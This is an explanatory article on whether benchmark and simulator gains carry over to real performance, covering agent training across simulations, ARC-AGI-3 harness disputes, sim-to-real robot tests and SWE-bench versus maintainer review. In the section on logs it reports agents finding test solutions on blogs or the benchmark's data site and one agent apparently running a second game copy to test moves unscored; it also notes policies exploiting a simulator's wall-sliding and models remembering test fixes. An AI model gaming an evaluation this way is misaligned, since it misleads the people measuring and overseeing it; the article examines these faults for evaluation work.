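| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 points | −3.2 points | −0.15 |

Scores in individual environments changed more than the averages, both up and down. Training on BabyAI cut the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score to 47.1 but lowered the ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8. A developer who tested the SearchQA-trained model in only one of these environments could conclude that search training improves agents or that it harms them, depending on the environment.

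By contrast, gains carried over to new tasks inside the same simulation. When Xi and colleagues trained the model only on WebShop's easy tasks, it gained 44.0 points on easy tasks and 60.1 on hard ones. It had evidently learned how to use that shop, which helped with any purchase there.

In the experiment, transfer between simulations depended on the background knowledge a task required and on what the agent could see and do. BabyAI, for instance, gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, while WebShop does not. An agent that has practised choosing from a list may struggle to produce its own actions, although the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

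In preliminary experiments reported in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), agents' scores in unfamiliar simulations fell during training while their scores in the training simulation rose. An engineer who tracked only the training simulation would miss the decline and keep training the agent.

In their main experiments, they looked for ways to prevent this by training a model in one of four simulations and testing it in the other three. Transfer was better after training that gave the agent more information to sort through and required longer plans. Realism was not the main factor. Practice on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more in the simulated laboratory than practice in ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld and the laboratory involve similar handling of objects.

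Four simulations are too few to establish such a pattern, but Liu and colleagues also tested part of it directly. When they added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, without changing the tasks, its performance in other simulations improved. A support team could take the same precaution with little effort by adding old notes and unrelated orders to its practice records. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its other abilities, even when it did not raise the training score.

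Transfer also depends on the subject. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, which are well represented in pretraining text. It reports hardly any transfer for abstract logic, and finds that moving to harder tasks can sharply reduce accuracy on simpler, related ones.

Surge AI's better results could be due to its much larger models or its more varied tasks. The studies differ in both, so we can't separate the two effects. Variety probably helps, since Xi and colleagues got their best overall balance by training on several simulations together. But repetition has to be limited. When Mehta and colleagues trained the office agent on the same 363 tasks a second and third time, it did not improve and eventually got worse.

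### The same tasks through different software

A model that has trained with one harness may have learned to work well only with that one.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, tested this with an agent for command-line work. They ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks and saved the computer's state each time it failed. A stronger model then tried to complete each task from the saved state, and the small model learned to imitate the successful attempts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the small model to recover from its own failures. They tested the original and trained versions on Terminal-Bench 2 with four harnesses.

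| Harness | Original model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 20.2% | 34.8% | 14.6 points |
| OpenHands | 15.7% | 28.1% | 12.4 points |
| Terminus-2 | 22.5% | 32.6% | 10.1 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 19.1% | 25.8% | 6.7 points |

The training helped with every harness, and between 46% and 85% of the original gain carried over to the other three. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the differences between those gains may be due to chance. The smallest gain was six more tasks solved, which on its own could not be distinguished from zero. The trained model also did better on other kinds of work, including an 11-point gain on a spreadsheet benchmark.

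Changing only the harness also moved the original model's score by almost seven points, about as much as the smallest gain from training. Kirgis and colleagues cite findings by the research groups Transluce and Epoch AI that supplying a missing tool often improves performance by more than 10%. According to Epoch AI, which they also cite on this point, models can perform worse in open-source harnesses because of how their companies trained them. A harness that treats all models identically can therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

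### ARC-AGI-3 and the 99.9% score

The biggest public argument about harnesses concerned the puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game takes place on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to work out the rules by experimenting, and then win. At least two of ten human testers completed each game when they first encountered it, while the best AI model scored 0.5% when the games were released in March 2026.

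The foundation divides the games into three sets:

- The 25 public games let anyone see the format. They are easier than the rest, and the foundation never uses them for official scores.
- The 55 semi-private games are for testing commercial models. The games have to pass through the companies' servers, so there is a small risk that they leak.
- The 55 fully private games decide a prize competition, and only a few partners have access to them.

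To show why public scores mean little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* mentions an entrant who found the public games an unreliable guide to the competition score. In the foundation's earlier puzzles, the public and private sets were similar, so a developer could generate vast numbers of lookalikes and train on them. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in those earlier puzzles without being told the code, so it had probably seen many of them.

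The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it is the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the agent used, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that uses 20 gets 25%, and one that uses 100 gets 1%. An agent that completed every level with 25% more actions than the baseline would score 64%.

At first the foundation tested every model through the same minimal harness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that this harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

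When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize foundation tested it on the semi-private games with the standard harness and with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning and summarised long records. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and OpenAI announced the higher figure. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

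TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared this 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models use that harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, a gain of 55 points.

TNW's headline is overstated, however. Sol had also been tested with a harness that kept its reasoning, and it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. It would probably have scored lower on the semi-private games, so Astra's gain with that kind of harness would be around 60 points or more. The harness greatly affected both models' scores, but Astra scored far higher than Sol with either one.

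ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and that a truly general AI should be able to cope with them. OpenAI argues that customers use its models with the reasoning kept, so a test without it measures a product nobody uses. Both arguments are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports both scores. The 99.9% is the relevant score for a customer who will use Astra with the adapter's settings, as long as she compares it with other models' scores in their own best settings.

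The adapter also differs from the harnesses that originally worried the foundation, which contained strategies for these particular games. With one of those harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. The harness's designers had been given three games, which did not include the one where the score rose, so the example shows that a specialised harness may or may not help with a new game. *ARC-AGI-3* instead cites it as evidence that such harnesses help only with games their designers have seen.

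Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, measured how much a harness changes the gain from a better model. He built four versions of an agent for the public games. One kept notes in plain words, and the others had to write a working program of each game, with different requirements for simplifying and checking it. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting raised the score by 18 to 32 points, depending on the version and the setting. He ran each combination only once, so some of that range is noise, but the newer model did better every time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer still, completed every public level, even in the version that kept plain notes. Because that model came out after the public games and he had no access to the private ones, Rodionov claims only that the public games are now too easy.

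Astra did well on unfamiliar games but did not improve at everything. According to TNW, it scored 61 on a broad index of AI abilities from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as its predecessor. It improved at long office tasks but got worse at some others, including banking support. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, and notes that the games in its tests have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

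### What the logs reveal

Unlike a score, an agent's log (the record of everything it saw and did) can often show whether the agent solved a task, found the answer somewhere or failed because the test was broken.

Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of all three. Agents in cybersecurity tests found the solutions on blogs, and agents in web-browsing tests went to the site that hosted the benchmark's data. A scoring error made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse on one benchmark, and overly strict grading made Claude Opus 4.5 look 17% worse on another. Such errors can create a false gain or hide a real one if they affect one version of an agent more than the next.

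A large evaluation produces too many logs to read in full, so the team searched for suspicious patterns. To find the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench, they started with tasks that almost every agent failed and that better agents failed relatively more often. They used language models to judge from the logs whether the agent should have passed, then checked the results by hand.

Logs can also show that a test was not properly isolated. In Rodionov's early experiments, the software around the agent revealed enough for it to identify the game and search the web. In another case, an agent apparently started a second copy of the game to try out moves without affecting its score. Rodionov closed these loopholes and left the affected results out of his study.

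The most useful logs for studying transfer show the same task before and after training. Mehta and colleagues compared such pairs for their office agent. One task was to list a library's catalogue. The original model wrote a file with only 44 books, read the same file back and reported the job complete. The trained model compared two views of the data and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before it continued.

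The team mostly read pairs in which the original model had failed and the trained one had passed, so they were bound to find improvements. Their counts across all 731 pairs from SWE-Bench Pro avoid this bias. After training, the share of attempts in which the agent ran a formal test of its code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. The training tasks involved no software engineering, and the reward did not mention testing. Checking is a habit that could plausibly carry over from spreadsheets to code, though these counts don't prove that it caused the higher scores.

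## Robots tested in simulation and then on hardware

Robotics researchers can directly measure how well performance in simulation carries over to hardware. The program that controls a robot, called a policy, turns camera images into movements, and it runs the same way with a real or simulated camera. A team can therefore copy a real room into a simulator, run the same policy from the same starting position in both, and compare the results. A customer support team can't make this comparison because it can't simulate its customers exactly.

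### Nine policies in a scanned room

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a 6.5 by 10 metre lab with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator used for a 2019 navigation competition. The robot had to drive to a given point and stop within 20 cm of it. The team trained nine policies, with different sensors and training settings, in simulated copies of other buildings. They ran each policy three times on each of five routes through each of three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and 405 in the scan. The robot runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

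With settings close to the competition's, almost every policy reached nearly all of its goals in simulation, while success on the robot varied widely. To summarise the relationship, Kadian and colleagues used the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²]

Here sᵢ is policy i's score in the simulator, hᵢ is its score on the hardware, and s̄ and h̄ are the averages over all policies. An r of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. For success rates, r was 0.18.

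If the two sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, the chance that the simulator picks the better of two random policies is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. At 0.18 that is 56%, hardly better than tossing a coin. The correlation was higher, at 0.60, for a score that also rewards short routes, but the simulator still put nine of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order. This is one of them:

| Policy | Simulator | Robot |
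|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Depth camera | 0.64 | 0.59 |

A team that relied on the simulator would have replaced the depth-camera policy with the colour-camera one, which scored 0.05 higher in simulation but 0.15 lower on hardware. The transfer ratio for that change is −3.

### Sliding along walls

Part of the cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games, instead of stopping. Some policies learned to use this to cut corners. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide could count as a shortcut through the wall, and some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible one. The real robot has bump sensors that make it stop on contact.

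Sliding also raised the scores of policies that had never learned to exploit it. The colour-camera policy in the table had trained with sliding switched off, yet its score fell from 0.69 to 0.42 when the team tested it without sliding. It had probably just hit walls often, which did not lower its score when sliding was on. The depth-camera policy fell only from 0.64 to 0.58, so the simulator ranked the two correctly once sliding was off.

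Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with sliding on and off, at eleven levels of random error in the simulated robot's movements, to find the combination that best matched the real robot's results. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.84 for success and from 0.60 to 0.88 for the route score. It also cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five.

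### Robot arms and SIMPLER

Handling objects is harder to simulate than driving, because a slight difference in grip can decide whether the robot succeeds. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that approximate real ones, to test policies trained on data from real robots. They replayed recorded commands and adjusted the simulated joints until the arm moved like the real one. They then placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours of the objects and the arm to the real ones.

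Li and colleagues wanted a measure that penalises serious ranking mistakes more than trivial ones. For each policy, they find the largest gap in real-world performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average those gaps. The two navigation policies above would score 0.15. Li and colleagues compared three ways of predicting how six policies would do on a real Google robot.

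| Predictor | Average correlation | Average ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting recorded actions | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| Simulator with randomly varied appearance | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| Simulator matched to the real scene | 0.92 | 0.056 |

The matched simulator clearly predicted hardware results best, but the choice of policies made prediction easier. Three of the six were snapshots of one policy at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end, and a simulator doesn't have to be very good to distinguish the first from the last.

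SIMPLER did much worse in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which tested five newer policies on nine tabletop tasks while varying conditions such as the lighting, the layout and the wording of instructions. Its average rank correlation with the real robot was 0.40, compared with 0.70 for REALM, a more recent simulator. These figures are rough because each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of change. A third simulator, VLA-Arena, ranked the five policies in the same order as the real robot when the wording changed, but its rank correlation was zero when the scene's appearance changed.

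### Real robots at seven universities

Even tests on hardware usually cover a few tasks in one laboratory. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities invent their own tasks and scenes, all with the same model of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server assigned the evaluator two policies without identifying them. The evaluator ran both from closely matched starting positions, scored their progress and said which was better. The team combined 612 comparisons of seven policies into a ranking, much as Chatbot Arena does for language models.

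To check that ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. RoboArena's ranking matched the ranking from this full set of runs better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This comparison favours RoboArena, because its own tasks supplied the reference ranking. Still, a policy meant to work in any room should be tested in more than one, and the developers couldn't prepare for tasks that evaluators made up on the spot. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that developers may eventually optimise for RoboArena too.

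Even thousands of runs may not be enough to rank every policy. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 5,106 RoboArena runs of seven policies with a method that limits the chance of any ranking mistake to 10%. The method placed two policies sixth and seventh but could not put the top five in order.

### Predicting the robots' results

Several newer simulators use RoboArena as their reference. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, which would happen by chance one time in 24. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 RoboArena picking tasks, and less certain results for opening and closing tasks. *MESA* (2026) found broad agreement after retraining each model design on data from its own simulator. Policies trained on real data succeeded too rarely to be ranked, so the agreement, like ImageNot's, applies only to model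 designs.

Other teams have replaced the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from video to predict the next image from a robot's camera. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the policy responds to that image. *WorldGym* (2025) was an early proposal for this method. World models may be useful for soft objects such as cloth, which are hard to simulate with equations.

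The success rates that world models predict for robot policies can be far from the real ones. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) compared five world models on drawer tasks and found average errors of 15 to 42 percentage points. A world model with large errors can still rank policies correctly, but the ranking may depend on technical settings. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two policies when they used fewer steps to generate each prediction.

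Reported correlations between world models' scores and real-robot results range from almost zero to almost perfect. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports 0.989, while Badithela and colleagues found 0.05 for another world model on six RoboArena policies. The choice of policies can account for a large part of such a difference. Those six had average progress scores between 0.35 and 0.46 on the robots, and a seventh averaged 0.05. A simulator that gave the six good policies identical scores and the bad one a lower score would have a correlation of 0.97 with the real results across all seven, but it would be useless for choosing among the six. A developer comparing two good versions of a policy therefore needs to know how well the simulator ranks good policies.

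### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is meant to help policies trained in simulation work in the real world. During training, the developer randomly changes features of the simulator, such as colours, lighting or friction, so that the policy can't rely on any one version. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with unrealistic random textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might be just one more variation for the model. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), developers usually calibrate the simulator to the real robot first so that the random variations cover real conditions.

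A high score across thousands of random variations of a simulator doesn't show that the policy will work on hardware. The developer chose what to vary and by how much, and reality may differ in some other way. If every variation lets the robot slide along walls, a policy can score well in all of them by sliding.

Variety that helps in training can make a test less accurate. SIMPLER's randomised scenes predicted real results less well than its matched ones. For drawer tasks, the correlation was 0.49 with randomised scenes and 0.94 with matched ones. In the navigation experiment, doubling the random movement error when training policies without sliding raised the real route score by 0.11 to 0.15 with each of three types of sensor input. Yet the simulator predicted the robot's results best with no movement error.

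### Tuning a benchmark until it agrees with reality

Kadian and colleagues tuned the simulator's settings to maximise the correlation between simulated and real performance. Other fields could do the same. For example, a customer support team could adjust its simulated customers until the benchmark ranked past versions of the agent in the same order as real customers had.

Tuning a simulator this way can overfit it to the systems used for tuning. The navigation team chose the best of 22 combinations of simulator settings using nine policies in one room, then reported the correlation for the same policies in the same room, so some of the rise to 0.84 may be luck. The benefit of removing sliding will probably carry over to other policies and rooms, because real robots don't slide. Setting movement error to zero is more doubtful, because real robots do move imprecisely, and the team suspects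 that its model of those errors was wrong.

*Practical Recipe* instead adjusted the policies, by giving them a small amount of training in REALM before the test. Ten demonstrations per task raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. With 20, the simulator became worse than before at showing which kinds of change hurt the policies most, probably because the policies had overfitted to it. *Practical Recipe* chose the best number of demonstrations by comparing with the same real-robot results it used to report the improvement. *RoboColiseum* (2026) proposes to keep refining a simulator in response to evaluation findings, but leaves measuring whether this works to future research.

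Correcting a fault is safer when it was found without looking at the rankings. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated such a fault in RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. In one run, a policy put a can in a basket and let go. The physics engine wrongly calculated that the can and the basket wall overlapped by almost 3 cm and pushed them apart in a single step. The can flew out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The team traced the fault to one number in the collision code, which later versions of the engine had already changed. They corrected it and compared five models' results in simulation with their results on a real robot.

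| Model | Original simulator | Repaired simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

The rank correlation between simulator and robot results rose from 0.40 to 0.97. The exact figure is unreliable because the top four models performed too similarly on the robot for 30 attempts to rank them. Zhou and colleagues also ran HyVLA another 200 times in the repaired simulator, and it succeeded 196 times. Including those runs moves HyVLA above LingBot-VLA in the simulator ranking and lowers the correlation to about 0.87. The models also had extra training on real demonstrations before the robot test, so the policies on the robot differed from those in the simulator.

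To run a held-out check of a tuned simulator, researchers would fix its settings, use it to predict how new policies will perform in a new room, and only then run the robot. Li and colleagues did something close to this on a small scale. In SIMPLER, the policy Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. It never succeeded with the simulator's original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the matched versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less affected. To check this outside the simulator, the team covered the real arm in several kinds of gift wrap, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X.

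## Coding agents judged by project maintainers instead of tests

Researchers had project maintainers, instead of tests, grade work that coding agents had already finished. Only the grader changed, so this experiment is narrower than moving a robot from a simulator to a real room, which changes the robot's surroundings.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies used as their standard measure of coding ability from 2024 to early 2026. Each of its 500 tasks starts from a real issue, a bug report or request that someone filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. In one issue, the login code in Django, a framework for building websites, searched the database for a user even when nobody had entered a username. The agent receives the text of the issue and all the project's code as it was before the fix. It explores and edits the code, then submits a patch, the set of lines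 it changed. The human fix for the Django issue added two lines.

Unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as expected, then grade the patch, and the agent never sees them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the patch hasn't broken anything that used to work. The agent fails the task if any test fails. An earlier version of the benchmark had many bad tests, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of its tasks and kept 500. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part, and three reviewed each task.

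In the projects themselves, a patch that passes the tests still needs approval from a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project. Maintainers read each proposed change, called a pull request, and either merge it into the shared code or ask for revisions. They care about things that tests can't detect, such as whether the next programmer will understand the code.

### What four maintainers accepted

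In March 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, had reviewed 296 patches written by five models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests, and METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. The blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise an old fix or an AI model's coding style. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

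The patches included 47 written by humans that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but on average rated them about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which reviewers differ. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%, which means its patches were accepted half as often as the human ones. The test scores don't need this correction because every human patch passes the tests.

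METR's counts imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57% of the issues and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 22%, a gap of 34.9 points. Dividing the second figure by the human baseline, the rate at which maintainers accepted human patches, raises it to about 33% and reduces the gap to 24.2 points. METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in this baseline. It comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap is therefore real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 30 points.

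The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests should have caught the first two kinds of failure.

### Whether the gains carried over

So far, the results show only that the two sets of scores differ in level. To find out whether improvement on the tests meant improvement in maintainers' judgments, METR fitted a trend line to each set of scores by model release date. A positive number in the third column means the maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores.

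| Data included | Level gap | Difference in yearly gain | Standard error of that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 points | 9.6 points | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 points | 15.5 points | 4.6 |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 points | 4.1 points | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 points | −12.1 points | 10.0 |
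| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 points | 21.4 points | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 points | 23.7 points | 10.5 |

The gap between test scores and maintainers' scores appears in every row, but the difference in how fast they rise does not. Leaving out GPT-5, the one model that did not lead the field, cuts that difference by more than half and makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR calls its evidence on the rate of improvement weak.

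The unadjusted difference of 15.5 points is significant, but part of it comes from how the two measures are scaled. A model that went from solving nothing to matching the human patches exactly would gain 100 points in test score but only 68 in raw acceptance rate.

Test scores rose by about 28 points a year, estimated from the number of passing patches and the models' release dates. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, which gives a transfer ratio of about two thirds. Given the uncertainty in that difference, the ratio could be anywhere from about a quarter to slightly more than 1.

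A ratio of two thirds wouldn't mean that newer models write worse code. If maintainers always accepted 58% of the patches that pass the tests, roughly the adjusted average here, a 28-point rise in the test pass rate would bring a 16-point rise in accepted patches, even with no change in the quality of a typical passing patch.

Individual upgrades varied more than the trend suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 passing patches and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but the share that maintainers accepted barely changed, because much of the gain came from patches that worked but were badly written. Sonnet 4.5, the next Claude model in the study, had only three more passing patches than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality. Test scores alone would therefore overstate the first upgrade and understate the second. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, about as many as the last two Claude models, but its code quality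 was substantially worse.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, used the maintainers' decisions to argue that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared METR's rising line with a flat one by predicting each model's result from a line fitted to the other models. The flat line predicted better, with an average squared error of 0.0100, against 0.0129 for the rising line.

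That is a typical error of about 10 points instead of 11, from five data points. The method also puts a rising line at a disadvantage here, because four of the models came out within about seven months of each other. When the oldest model is left out, the line has to be extrapolated eight months back from that short cluster. The re-analysis is a fair warning that METR's data don't establish improvement in accepted patches, but the data don't establish a lack of improvement either.

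### The earlier study with harder tasks

METR had made a smaller comparison the year before. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects that had taken part in METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed. The agent passed the human developers' tests on 38% of the issues. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes.

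Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, and none of the four was mergeable. Even if 30% of test-passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about a quarter of the time. All four patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't properly do what the issue asked. Patches that had failed the tests had these non-functional faults about as often, so in this small sample passing the tests was a poor guide to the rest of the work.

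The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the issues. Even an unmergeable patch might therefore save most of the work, although the estimate is rough and leaves out the time needed to find what is wrong.

The two studies' acceptance rates aren't comparable. The human fixes in the 2025 study changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, and the 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a fault.

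### One attempt and no feedback

One could object that METR judged the agents unfairly, because each agent had one attempt without feedback, while a human developer can revise a pull request after reading the reviewer's comments. METR agrees with much of this. It does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and it expects that better prompts would fix many of the problems with style and project conventions. It also does not claim to have compared AI and humans on equal terms, since the human patches were finished versions that the projects had already merged.

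The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, which limits what we can conclude about them but doesn't explain the gap between the maintainers' and the tests' results, because the maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests were run on. However well an agent might respond to comments, a test score of 60% doesn't mean it will resolve 60% of a project's issues by itself.

For a company that plans to review the agent's work, the useful measure would be the total time until a patch is ready to merge, including the reviewer's time. METR suggests a study that compares agents with people on this measure. The same study could compare an old and a new version of one agent to show whether gains on the tests save anyone time. Even if reviewers accepted no more of its first attempts, the new version could save time by needing two rounds of comments instead of five.

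### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

The maintainers' decisions are noisy, but the tests are also flawed. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required some detail of the original fix. For example, the original fix for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, added a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the tests load the function by name, so a working fix that calls it anything else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests check for three because the original developer fixed all three at once.

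These faults make scores too low. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so if no legitimate solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated.

Contamination makes scores too high. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Given a fragment of the Django issue about missing usernames, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from another project's code. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI showed that every model it tested remembered some tasks, but not how much this raised scores.

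One indication of the size is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. The best published score had risen by six points in the previous six months. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

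The two errors don't cancel out, because a remembered fix helps most on tasks whose tests reject every other fix. Suppose that the tests for 80 of the 500 tasks accept only the original fix. A model that can fix 60% of issues and remembers nothing will pass 252 of the other 420 tasks, for a score of 50.4%. A successor that is no better at programming but remembers the fixes for 40 of the faulty tasks will score 58.4%. A successor that remembers nothing but can fix 70% of issues will score 58.8%. The two successors' scores are almost the same, although only the second would be more useful than the original model to a project with new bugs.

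OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other companies to do the same. It concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the audit, which shows that a small gain near the top of the scale can't be interpreted but doesn't show that the models had stopped improving.

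The audit also seems to contradict METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. When METR checked this, maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only one of 27 issues. But with a sample that small, the true rate could be nearly one in five, and a faulty test still gives the right result when it rejects a patch that is wrong anyway. METR's results changed little when it corrected for the rate it had found.

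### Tests that let bad patches through

A third kind of error also raises scores when tests are too weak to reject a wrong patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran each project's full test suite on passing patches from three tools, instead of only the test files that the original fix had changed, and found that between 7.2% and 8.4% of the patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests and repaired the program that reads the results, which changed 24.4% of the positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

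*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests further and rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent fell to fifth place. In the terms used for ImageNet, neither the level of the scores nor the ranking carried over, though the agents that changed places had similar scores.

Stricter tests also give wrong results. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) re-examined 60 Django patches that had passed the original tests and failed the strengthened ones. Eight were correct, and seven of those had failed because a new test required a detail of the official fix that the issue never specified. OpenAI had found the same fault in the original tests. Of 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests, three were wrong.

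When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and human engineers found faults in 34.1%. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

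OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra criticises the company for not publishing a list of the tasks it considers broken. Without that list, nobody else can recalculate the scores on the sound tasks.

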